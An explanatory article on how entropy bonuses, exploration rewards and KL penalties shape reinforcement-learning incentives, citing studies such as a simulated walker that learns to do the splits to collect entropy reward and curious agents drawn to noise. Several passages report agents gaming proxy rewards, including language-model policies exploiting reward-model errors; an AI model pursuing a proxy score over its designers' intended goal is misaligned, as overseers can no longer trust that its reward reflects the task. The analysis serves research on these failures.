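# Unintended incentives created by entropy bonuses, exploration rewards and KL penalties

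## What are entropy bonuses, exploration rewards and KL penalties?

Entropy bonuses, exploration rewards and KL penalties are terms that designers add to the score a reinforcement learning system learns to raise. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase the numerical reward it receives for its actions. The task reward is given for the job itself, while an added term rewards or penalises something else, such as acting randomly, reaching unfamiliar situations, or departing from earlier behaviour. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) gave a simulated two-legged robot a task reward for walking forward and an entropy bonus for acting randomly. Partway through training, the robot did the splits and stayed there, because a longer run collected more of the bonus.

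### How an agent learns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat to introduce the basic terms. The state is the room's current temperature, and the actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy, π, gives each action a probability in each state, so π(on | 65°F) is the probability that the thermostat turns the heater on at 65°F. Training turns a policy that switches the heater on and off regardless of temperature into one that heats the room when it is cold.

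One run from start to finish is an episode. It can end because something decisive happens (the robot falls over) or because time runs out. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The agent's objective is the expected return, so an action with no immediate reward can still be worth taking.

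Most of the systems in question learn by a policy gradient. The agent runs its current policy for a while, and the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with a baseline, such as the average return. It then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions that beat the baseline become more probable and the others less so. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the work on language models, is a version of this that limits the size of each step. A policy gradient learns only from actions the policy takes, which is largely why entropy bonuses and exploration rewards exist.

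### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

When there are two actions, a policy that picks each half the time has the maximum entropy, log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that picks one action 90 per cent of the time has entropy 0.325, and a policy that always picks the same one has entropy zero. With continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, entropy can be negative. A uniform choice over the interval from −1 to 1 has entropy 0.69, while one over an interval of length one half has entropy −0.69.

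Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two policies. It is the average, over the actions that the first policy takes, of the log-ratio of their probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

If π chooses between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference policy π_ref chooses each with probability 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.368 nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. The divergence depends on the order of the policies, and putting π_ref first gives 0.511 nats. Penalties in language-model training normally put the trained policy first. Lambert points out that, in this order, the penalty is large when the trained policy puts substantial probability where the reference policy puts very little.

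### Three objectives and the reasons for them

| Added term | What training maximises | What designers hope to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | expected return, with r + α·H(π) as the reward at each step | settling too early on a mediocre policy |
| Exploration reward | expected return, with r + λ·b as the reward at each step | never finding a rare reward |
| KL penalty | expected proxy reward − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) | exploiting errors in a learned reward |

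Here r is the task reward, b is a reward for novelty, surprise or learning, and α, λ and β are weights the designers choose.

The entropy bonus is meant to prevent premature convergence, in which an agent settles on an action before exploring enough. Methods that search directly for a policy usually explore through the policy's own randomness. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes how maximising expected return shifts probability toward the actions that look best so far, so exploration usually dwindles. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 on every press and another gives 10 with probability one in five, for an average of 2. The better button will give nothing on its first four presses 41 per cent of the time. If this lowers the probability of choosing it to 1 per cent, the agent will try it about once in a hundred presses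 and take a very long time to correct the mistake. An entropy bonus makes such a lopsided policy score worse. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the term's role in PPO in the same way, as a guard against overconfidence in particular actions.

Randomness at each step doesn't help much when the reward is far away. Researchers call such rewards sparse. Yu and colleagues trained agents on a set of tasks in which a robot arm must push or lift an object to a target, with a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 at every other moment. An arm that never reaches the goal receives −1 at each of its 50 steps whatever it does, so its returns are all the same and the policy gradient has no signal about which actions are better. If reaching a reward takes twenty correct choices in a row between two actions, a uniformly random policy finds it about once in a million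 episodes.

An exploration reward adds a signal that the training system computes for itself, so researchers also call it an intrinsic reward. Common versions give more reward for states the agent has seldom visited or for outcomes it failed to predict. Amin and colleagues use a distinction from the early 1990s between undirected exploration, which relies on chance, and directed exploration, which draws on what the agent has already learned. Ordinary randomness in a policy is undirected, whereas a reward for rarely visited states is directed and will lead the agent through familiar states to reach them.

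The two problems are easy to confuse because people describe both as a lack of exploration. *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a method for sparse rewards and for deceptive ones, which lead away from the best solution, but does not address premature convergence. The method also rewards a policy for its distance from the agent's earlier policies, which is roughly the opposite of a KL penalty. Whether designers should encourage or penalize departure from past behaviour depends on how much they trust the reward that pulls the agent away from it.

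People who train language models often have reason not to trust the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for tasks where people can judge quality but can't write a formula for it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from a language model that had already learned from example summaries of Reddit posts. Human labelers compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of the two a labeler would prefer. They then used PPO to train the language model to raise the reward model's score. An episode here is one prompt and one response, the reward is given for the whole response, and there is no discounting. The score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the quality of the summary, which is the true reward because it is what the researchers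 cared about.

A reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used at most 60,000 human judgments to fit the reward model but trained the policy for two million episodes, which gave the policy many chances to find text that scored well for bad reasons. Ziegler and colleagues therefore penalized the policy for its KL divergence from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues later used the same penalty for two purposes: to keep outputs close to those the reward model had seen, and to act as an entropy bonus that stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. In the earlier work, the penalty also helped define the task. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, they asked labelers about the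 style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and relevant. Removing the penalty would therefore have changed what the model was being trained to do.

### Entropy cost and entropy reward

An entropy bonus can enter training in two places. Many papers use one name for both, but Yu and colleagues distinguish an entropy reward from an entropy cost. An entropy reward counts toward the return, so the estimated value of an action includes the entropy the agent will collect in all later states. The agent can therefore plan to reach states where its own policy is random. An entropy cost enters only when the algorithm updates the policy at the current state. It pushes the action probabilities at that state toward evenness and doesn't affect the estimated value of reaching other states.

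An agent at a junction can take a narrow corridor, where only one action makes sense at each step, or an open hall, where many actions are equally good. Both lead to the same task reward in the same number of steps. An entropy reward makes the hall worth more, because the agent can act randomly all the way across it. Under an entropy cost the two routes are worth the same, and the term only discourages the agent from choosing one of them every time. PPO normally uses an entropy cost. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for controlling robots and the one that produced the splits, uses both.

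KL penalties can also go in either the reward or the loss. Lambert describes how PPO subtracts the KL penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) from the reward before estimating how good that token was, so the estimate for an early token includes the penalties on later tokens. Group relative policy optimization, a simpler relative of PPO that is common in training models to reason, usually adds the penalty directly to the loss as a separate term for each token.

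### How the terms relate

Entropy and KL divergence are closely connected. Expanding the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref(a)]

where E_π is the average over actions that π takes. A KL penalty is thus an entropy bonus plus a payment for doing what the reference policy considers likely. If the reference policy is uniform over n actions, the second part equals −log n whatever the agent does, and only the entropy is left to influence the choice. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, apart from a constant. The two-action figures agree: 0.325 − 0.693 = −0.368.

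With a finite set of actions, an entropy reward and a KL penalty toward the uniform policy differ only by a constant. The constant doesn't change how the actions rank at any one step, but it matters when the agent controls how many steps there are. The entropy reward adds zero or more at each step, which favours longer episodes, while the KL penalty subtracts zero or more, which favours shorter ones.

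Designers sometimes combine a KL penalty with an entropy bonus. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to slip errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them. They gave each model a KL penalty toward its starting policy and an entropy bonus, to stabilise the contest. By the identity above, the two terms are equivalent to one stronger KL penalty toward a flattened copy of the starting policy. If the terms have equal weights and the starting policy splits 90/10 between two options, the combined penalty pulls the model toward a 75/25 split.

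The identity also leads to a formula for the best policy. Consider one decision with reward r(a) for each action and the objective E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The policy that maximises it is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Ziegler and colleagues stated this result for language models in 2019, and Lambert derives it in full. The heart of the proof is a rearrangement: the objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do as well.

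The formula is sometimes called an exponential tilt because it shifts the reference policy's probabilities toward actions with higher reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a worse answer 90 per cent of the time and a better one 10 per cent, and the better answer earns 1 more unit of reward. The optimal policy gives the better answer 23 per cent of the time at β = 1, 45 per cent at β = 0.5 and 99.96 per cent at β = 0.1. With a uniform reference policy, the same formula gives the optimum under an entropy bonus, π* proportional to exp(r/α). The formula applies directly to RLHF, where a response counts as one action, and this affects which answers a language model keeps and which it loses. In tasks with many steps, the total expected return after the action replaces r(a), including any bonuses or penalties collected later.

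Exploration rewards have no such formula. In a single decision, the best policy takes the action with the highest r + λ·b. But b usually changes as the agent learns, since a state stops being novel after enough visits, so the agent can end up optimizing a reward that its own progress keeps changing.

A KL penalty also makes the reward depend on the policy being trained. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) rewrites the penalised objective as ordinary expected reward, with a new reward function that adds β times the log-ratio of the reference policy's probability to the trained policy's. An answer therefore earns less reward as the policy gives it more often. For a fixed proxy reward, this keeps the optimal policy from becoming deterministic.

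### Two meanings of "incentive"

An added term can create an incentive in two senses. In the first, the optimum of the objective favours some behaviour, so a perfect optimiser with unlimited training would show it. The exponential tilt describes incentives of this kind, and theorems can establish them. In the second, the training process drifts toward some behaviour, whether or not the optimum includes it. Only experiments can establish this kind of incentive, and their results may depend on the algorithm, the data and the random seed. The agent doesn't need to know about the added term in either case.

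Ziegler and colleagues measured how far a trained policy was from the optimum. In one test they used a sentiment classifier in place of human judges, so they knew the reward function exactly. They could then estimate the best achievable reward at a given divergence by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, the trained policy's reward was still well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For a fixed reward model and a fixed β, the formula has only one optimum, so these differences would have to come from the path of training. In some experiments they adjusted β during training, by at most 2 per cent per update, to steer the divergence to a target.

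Entropy bonuses also give only loose control over entropy. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on a reasoning model, describes training runs on a three-billion-parameter model that used the same bonus coefficient on different problems. Entropy fell on mathematics problems despite the bonus, but rose out of control on a mixture of mathematics and code. Different problems have different rewards, so the optimum may have moved too. Even so, the coefficient evidently set how strongly entropy was rewarded without determining how much entropy the run would end up with.

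Some of the benefit of entropy comes only from its effect on the learning process. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) that finding a good policy is hard even with exact gradients, because of the shape of the objective. In some environments, a more random policy smoothed the objective, connected separate local optima and allowed larger learning steps. A designer who wants only this effect can shrink the bonus toward zero during training, so that the final objective is the task reward alone. That removes the incentive in the first sense, but behaviour learned earlier in training can persist. The robot was still doing the splits after its entropy bonus had become very small.

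## What does an entropy bonus make an agent seek or avoid?

An agent collects an entropy reward at every step until the episode ends. When the reward is positive, the agent can earn more by prolonging the episode, even if the delay doesn't help with the task. Yu and colleagues call this reward inflation. An entropy reward also raises the value of states where many actions are equally good and lowers the value of states where only one exact action works. An entropy cost does not directly create either incentive.

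### Reward inflation

The simplest demonstration is Yu and colleagues' SIMPLECHAIN, a row of five nodes numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts at node 0, moves left or right at each step, and loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches node 4, the only place the episode can end. On the quickest run, the agent takes four steps and loses at most 0.2.

The agent moves by picking a number between −1 and 1. Anything below 0.8 takes it left and the rest takes it right. An untrained policy picks roughly uniformly, which gives an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. With α = 0.2 the entropy reward is about 0.14 per step, so after the step penalty the agent gains 0.09 for each step on which it doesn't finish.

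The agent can gain reward by never finishing, even if it has to give up some randomness to avoid node 4. A policy that picks only numbers below 0.8 has an entropy of log 1.8, or 0.59, and still gains about 0.07 per step. Training cuts each episode off at 50 steps, but the algorithm estimates values as if the episode continued. At a discount factor of 0.99, gaining 0.07 per step forever is worth nearly 7. An agent that always moves right must pick numbers from an interval of length 0.2, where its entropy is at most −1.61, so the entropy bonus becomes a penalty of at least 0.32 per step.

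Yu and colleagues compared standard soft actor-critic (SAC) with two variants on this task, using nine random seeds for each version. SACLite drops the entropy reward and keeps the entropy cost. SACZero keeps the reward but subtracts its running average, so that an average step gains nothing from it. With α fixed at 0.2, SAC made almost no progress, and its estimates of future reward kept rising throughout training. SACLite and SACZero both learned to reach the end. When the algorithm adjusted α automatically, SAC eventually succeeded every time, but it needed more training than the other two.

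The researchers then changed node 4 into an ordinary node where the agent could stay without penalty, so the task had no end. All three versions now spent the optimal 47 of their 50 steps there. In an endless task, adding the same amount to every step's reward does not change the ranking of policies, so this result supports the view that the ending caused the problem.

An entropy bonus can also encourage an agent to end an episode early, because the entropy of a continuous action distribution can be negative, and the bonus then reduces the reward at each step. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.1 for each step it stays upright and chooses each action from an interval of length 0.5. Its entropy can't exceed ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so with an entropy coefficient of α = 0.2, its total reward per step is at most 0.1 − 0.14 = −0.04. If falling over ends the episode without a penalty, the robot maximizes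 its return by falling over immediately.

The units used for actions can even affect whether the agent gains by continuing or by stopping. If designers rescale a motor command to run from −1 to 1 instead of from −0.25 to 0.25, its maximum entropy rises from −0.69 to 0.69. An incentive to stop may then become an incentive to continue, although the robot can make the same movements. The entropy reward can also change sign during a single training run. SAC usually adjusts α to hold the policy's entropy near a target, which Yu and colleagues set at about −1.61 per action dimension for the two-legged walker. The entropy reward therefore favoured long episodes early in training and would have favoured short ones later, though α is normally small by then.

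### The walker that did the splits

The walking robot earned reward in proportion to the distance it covered, up to a total of 300 for reaching a distant goal. Falling ended the episode and carried a penalty of 100, and each episode lasted at most 1,600 steps. Yu and colleagues started training with α = 1. Just after one million steps of training, most episodes began to run to the time limit, with the robot doing the splits and collecting entropy rewards. Those rewards faded at about 1.2 million steps. At two million steps, when they were very small, the robot was still in the same position.

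The entropy reward was only part of the cause. The penalty of 100 for falling already gives the robot a reason to keep still, and SACLite and SACZero also went through a phase of doing so. They left it quickly, whereas SAC took a long time to recover. On a harder version of the task, with pits, stairs and other obstacles, SACZero did worse than SACLite. SACZero subtracts the average entropy reward, which removes most of the incentive to prolong an episode, so the entropy reward must have been doing some other harm.

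### Where the entropy reward made a difference

Yu and colleagues then compared the three versions on a wide range of simulated tasks, again starting with α = 1 and letting the algorithm adjust it.

| Tasks | Can the agent's actions end an episode? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (4 tasks) | No | SAC did much worse than SACLite at pushing and at picking up an object. SACZero matched SACLite at pushing but did worse at sliding and picking up. |
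| Locomotion (Hopper, Ant, Walker2D, HalfCheetah) | Yes, except in HalfCheetah | All three were very close. SACZero beat SAC only on HalfCheetah. |
| DeepMind control suite (8 tasks) | No | SACLite did much better than SAC on three tasks and about the same on five. SACZero did no better than SAC. |
| Safety Gym (6 tasks) | No | SAC learned more slowly on four tasks but ended with similar success rates. On the two pushing tasks it had low success and still broke the safety limit when training ended. |

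Reward inflation can't account for the differences on tasks that never end. Yu and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that the average entropy reward drifts as α and the policy change, so the values the algorithm has to estimate keep changing. The second is that the entropy reward obscures the task reward by changing how much each step matters relative to the others. SACZero helps to separate the two because it subtracts the average entropy reward, which removes the drift but leaves the differences between steps. Drift seems to explain the arm's trouble with pushing, where SACZero did as well as SACLite. The second explanation fits the sliding and control suite results better.

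In Safety Gym, a robot had to reach a goal while breaking a safety rule no more than once in 2,000 steps. The algorithm was already adjusting the weight on safety during training, and the entropy reward was changing too. SACZero again did about as well as SACLite, which suggests that drift in the entropy reward was the problem.

The results in locomotion may be close because an extra incentive to stay up does little harm there. Three of those tasks end when the robot falls, which also cuts off the task reward for moving forward, so the incentive mostly agrees with what the designers want.

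Results from video games fit this reading. *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation* (Choe and Kim, 2025) reports tests of a discrete-action version of SAC on 16 games. This version did reasonably well only in games where surviving longer raises the score, and failed in games such as Plunder and Leaper, where an agent can keep acting without earning any reward.

SACLite's remedy also works for discrete actions. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) removed entropy from the value estimates of discrete SAC but kept it in the policy update, then tested the altered algorithm on 20 Atari games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, its average over the middle half of its runs was 0.92, compared with 0.78 for DQN, a standard algorithm for such games. Unaltered discrete SAC did much worse than either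 when it adjusted α automatically, but it could do well with a fixed α tuned separately for each game. Much of its poor performance on Atari therefore came from combining an entropy reward with automatic adjustment of α.

The entropy cost was a different matter. When Asad and colleagues removed that as well, the score fell to about zero.

### States with many equivalent actions

The preference for an open hall over a narrow corridor can outweigh the task reward. Suppose α = 0.1 and an agent must choose between two five-step routes. One earns a task reward of 0.5 but has only one acceptable action at each step, so the agent earns no entropy bonus. The other earns no task reward but has four equally good actions at each step. Ignoring discounting, the agent can earn an entropy bonus of 0.1 × 5 × ln 4 ≈ 0.69 there, more than the 0.5 from the first route. Under the exponential-tilt formula, the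 optimal policy takes the unrewarded route about 87 per cent of the time. It favours the rewarded route only if α is below about 0.072.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, observed this preference in a grid world with a fenced-off cliff. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches the right-hand column. The fence blocks one of the four moves in each cell beside the cliff, so the maximum entropy there is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. As the researchers raised α, the agent's most likely path moved away from the fence and took longer to reach the target. The fence also reduces the entropy available one cell further from the fence, because moves toward the edge become less attractive.

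When entropy was the only objective, an agent starting on the left headed for the top left-hand corner instead of the target. It could have acted with complete freedom at the target, but it would have had to pass the fence to get there. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar objective as a general theory of behaviour, including animal behaviour. Under this theory, an agent seeks rewards only as a means to keep moving.

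Massiani and colleagues found the same tendency in simulated robots. They gave a pendulum a target angle of 40 degrees, which its motor was too weak to hold, and counted any angle beyond 90 degrees as a failure. Agents with a higher α kept the pendulum closer to upright, where more actions were safe. Raising α gave a one-legged hopping robot a slower gait in some cases, and in others made it stand still and collect the reward for staying healthy.

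Keeping away from states with few safe actions can make an agent more robust to errors in its own movements. But an entropy bonus encourages the agent to avoid a hazard only if the hazard reduces its options. When Massiani and colleagues replaced the fence with a penalty for going over the cliff, a high enough α outweighed any fixed penalty and made the policy less safe, because an entropy reward favours giving every available action some probability, including the dangerous ones.

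If going over the cliff ends the episode, the agent also loses all the entropy bonus it could have collected later. With four actions, α = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that loss can be as large as about 14. The agent would lose the same amount by reaching a goal that ends the episode, which is another example of reward inflation.

The number of available actions is also a poor measure of how many different outcomes an agent can produce. If four buttons open the same door, an agent can earn an entropy bonus for varying which one it presses, although the outcome is always the same. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed rewarding the entropy of the next state instead. Duplicate buttons then earn no extra reward, though an agent can still gain by going where the environment itself is unpredictable.

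An entropy bonus can also bias an agent that builds objects piece by piece towards objects that can be built in more ways. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) compares entropy-regularised learning with a method designed to produce each finished object in proportion to its reward. In a deterministic setting where the reward comes only at the end, an agent with an entropy reward produces each object in proportion to its reward multiplied by the number of ways to build it. If the parts can be added in any order, there are 6 ways to build a three-part object and 720 ways to build a six-part one. At equal reward, the agent would make a given six-part object 120 times as often as a given three-part one, even if its designers had no interest in the number of parts.

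### Tasks that need exact actions

An agent drawn to states with many good actions will undervalue states where success requires precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a two-step example. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, where the agent picks again. This time, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and any other number loses 20. A positive first number leads to a bad state, where every choice loses 1.

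With α = 1, the good state is worth about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61, because the agent must keep its random actions within an interval of length 0.2 to get the reward. The bad state is worth −1 + log 2 = −0.31. After discounting, the values are −0.603 and −0.304, so the entropy reward gives the bad state the higher value, even though its reward is always −1 and the good state offers a reward of 1.

The optimal policy for this objective would choose the bad state only about 57 per cent of the time. SAC lost in nearly every run because its policy has a single peak, and training placed that peak in the middle of the wrong half. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

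A smaller α would fix this example, since the good state is worth more whenever α is below about 0.87, but it wouldn't fix the general problem. Zhang and colleagues show that for any α, there is a payoff for the bad state that makes the good state worth more under ordinary reinforcement learning and the bad state worth more under entropy-regularised learning.

They also prove a much broader theorem, which applies to any state in any task with continuous actions. They insert new states just after the chosen state, each with one set of actions that leads back to the original task and another that leads to a dead end. This lets them make any policy they like the entropy-regularised optimum at that state, without changing what is optimal elsewhere or what would be optimal without entropy. If they do this at every state, they can make the entropy-regularised optimum earn as little reward as the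 worst policy in the original task. More training or better exploration would not help, because the bad policy is optimal under the entropy-regularised objective. The theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary tasks contain such traps, because it concerns tasks that the researchers are free to construct.

Their experiments suggest that some do. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC learned to fly the drone under simplified physics, but it always failed in the realistic version, where the agent had to set each rotor's speed separately and PPO could succeed.

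SAC and PPO differ in more than their use of entropy, so these gaps are not conclusive. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence by training a second value network on SAC's own experience, without the entropy reward. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, the ordinary network gave higher values to actions that took it further off course, toward states where the policy was highly random. The network without entropy gave its highest values to a small region of actions that would have brought the vehicle back. SAC had evidently collected the experience it needed to learn this correction, but the entropy reward distorted the values it learned from that experience.

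Zhang and colleagues then altered SAC to use the second network wherever the two networks disagreed strongly. The altered agent steered and braked to return to the path, and the drone learned to lift itself toward its track. The researchers don't recommend this method as a practical algorithm, because comparing the networks reliably is unrealistic when there are many actions to consider.

The same distortion can help. SAC beat PPO on three other tasks, including one where an agent had to get around a wall. PPO settled in front of the wall, because approaching it brought an immediate reward, while SAC found a way past. With the hopping robot, SAC leaned forward at a point in training when a steadier pose looked better based on its experience so far, and the risky movement led to a faster gait. An entropy reward makes the agent misjudge the current value of actions in both kinds of task, and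 whether that is useful depends on whether the agent can recover from the actions it overvalues.

### Keeping the entropy reward but shortening its reach

Choe and Kim accept that the entropy reward causes inflation but argue that the reward is worth keeping. Their method estimates future entropy and future task reward separately, gives entropy its own discount factor, and adds the two estimates to decide which actions to make more likely. Collecting the same entropy at every step forever is worth 100 times one step's amount at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 5 times at 0.8. With the lower factor, the agent can still favour states with more options just ahead but gains much less by wandering indefinitely.

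In the paper's example, a small grid where the shortest route takes 10 steps, adding an entropy reward to PPO in the simplest way produced routes of about 10 steps at a weight of 0.002, but 148 steps at 0.003 and 206 at 0.004. Estimating the entropy reward separately was not enough by itself. With the entropy discount at 0.99, the paper's method took about 11 steps at a weight of 0.003 but 252 at 0.004. Lowering the discount to 0.9 brought the longest of these routes down to 12 steps.

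On the 16 games, Choe and Kim trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on 100 new ones. Their method averaged a normalised score of 0.54, against 0.42 for PPO with an ordinary entropy cost. They tuned their settings on three of the games, including BigFish and Dodgeball, where scores rose by 55 and 60 per cent. But the largest gain, 116 per cent, was in Plunder, which they hadn't used for tuning. In a puzzle where the agent must find a key to open a door, their method succeeded with all 10 random seeds and PPO with 3, although both were sensitive to other settings.

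These results weaken the case for always removing the entropy reward, but they contradict Yu and colleagues less than they appear to. On four robot-control tasks closer to the ones Yu and colleagues studied, Choe and Kim's method either matched the usual entropy cost or beat it by a modest margin. The method also lies between an entropy reward and an entropy cost. If its entropy discount were set to zero, it would count only the current step's randomness and act as an entropy cost. Much of the benefit may come from counting entropy a few steps ahead, which is safer than counting it a hundred steps ahead when the agent can control how long an episode lasts.

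### Why shrinking α can come too late

Even after α has shrunk almost to zero, the agent still has to learn the new optimal policy, starting from what it learned under the larger entropy bonus. SAC lowers α when the policy's entropy is above its target, whether or not the agent has learned the task. By the time α is small, the agent may have gathered most of its experience in states that were attractive only for their entropy, and its value estimates may still include entropy bonuses it can no longer collect.

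The smaller α also weakens exploration, because SAC uses the same weight for the entropy reward and the entropy cost. Yu and colleagues argue that a policy can then remain stuck in a local optimum. For example, to get up from the splits and learn to walk, the walker had to try movements that might reduce its reward by 100, but it had already lost much of the randomness that would have led it to try them.

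Starting with a smaller α does not reliably solve the problem. When Yu and colleagues lowered the initial α from 1 to 0.1, SAC improved on the walker and on a spacecraft-landing task but still had trouble pushing objects. The same change hurt SACLite on the harder walking task and SACZero on a car-racing task, apparently because both needed the extra exploration.

*Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes exploration depend on performance instead. For continuous actions, the method sets a minimum standard deviation of σ₀(1 − g), where σ₀ is the starting minimum and g is the share of the best possible reward that the agent currently earns. A robot stuck in the splits would have a g near zero, so its actions would have to stay almost as varied as at the start. Because the minimum is a constraint and not a reward, the agent can't collect more reward from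 it by prolonging an episode. Yan and colleagues found that the method matched or improved on the final performance of strong existing algorithms across a set of difficult robot tasks. It needs an estimate of the best possible reward, and if that estimate were far too low, the protection would disappear before the agent had learned the task.

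## What are curious agents drawn to?

An entropy bonus rewards randomness in the agent's choices, whereas an exploration reward depends on what the agent observes, so it encourages the agent to visit particular places and cause particular events. Researchers often call an agent with an exploration reward "curious". What attracts the agent depends on how the training system measures novelty, and several popular measures give high scores to experiences the agent can learn nothing from.

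### Measuring novelty

The simplest exploration reward counts visits. A typical version is

b = 1/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s. The reward falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Exact counts are little use when the state is a game screen, because the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore introduced pseudo-counts. A model assigns each screen a probability, and the training system checks how much that probability rises when the model trains on the screen once more. If ρ and ρ′ are the probabilities before and after, the pseudo-count is roughly 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1). A screen whose probability rises by 10 per cent has a pseudo-count of about 10 and earns 0.32, while one whose probability doubles has a pseudo-count of 1 and earns 1.

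Another approach rewards the agent for outcomes it fails to predict:

b = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ reduces the next screen s′ to a short list of numbers, its features, and f is a network that predicts those features from the current state and action. The features can come from a network with random weights or from one that learns to identify the agent's action from the screens before and after it. The second kind, called inverse-dynamics features, should mostly represent things the agent can affect.

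Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the need to predict the future. Their reward is

b = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

where f is a network with random weights that never change, and f̂ is a second network that learns to copy f's output on the screens the agent has seen. The copy is usually poor on unfamiliar screens, so the error works as a measure of novelty. The usual abbreviation is RND.

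Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. It equals the KL divergence of the agent's beliefs after the observation from its beliefs before. It is the hardest of these rewards to compute because it requires a probability for every way the environment might work, and large neural networks can only approximate these probabilities.

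### Surprise that learning cannot remove

Suppose each possible outcome x of an action has true probability p(x), and the agent's model gives it probability q(x). A standard measure of surprise is −log q(x), and its average is

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = KL(p ‖ q) + H(p)

The KL divergence is the model's error, which learning can reduce to zero, but the entropy H(p) is the randomness of the outcome itself, which learning doesn't change. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward for prediction error therefore converges to the entropy, and the agent can keep collecting it indefinitely.

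Two coins show the difference between surprise and information. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds, the first toss gives 0.693 nats of both surprise and information about the coin, and later tosses give neither. A coin that the agent knows to be fair gives 0.693 nats of surprise on every toss but no information about the coin.

The noisy-TV problem is named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent never leaves a television showing static. Suppose a remote control picks one of ten channels at random, so each press gives log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of surprise. With an exploration weight λ of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever earns a total discounted bonus of 0.01 × 2.3 × 100 = 2.3. If the task gives a reward of 1 and finishing it ends the episode, the agent gets more reward by continuing to press the button.

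In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) calculated how strongly noise attracts an agent that maximises the entropy of its observations. If the agent can divide its time freely among states, the optimal share for each state is proportional to exp(h), where h is the entropy of what it sees there. This is the exponential tilt again, with entropy in place of reward. Given 99 rooms that never change and one with a screen that shows any of 1,000 images at random, the agent would spend 91 per cent of its time in front of the screen.

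*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) divides the average squared error into noise, bias and variance. An explorer should look for the variance, which comes from having too little experience, but the training system observes only the total error. Bias comes from a model that cannot represent what is happening, so an event that isn't truly random but is too complicated for the model can hold the agent's attention just as static does.

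### A television in a maze

Curiosity often works well in video games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games with prediction error as the only reward. With inverse-dynamics features, the agents scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the games. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is because game designers tend to show players new things as they progress. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

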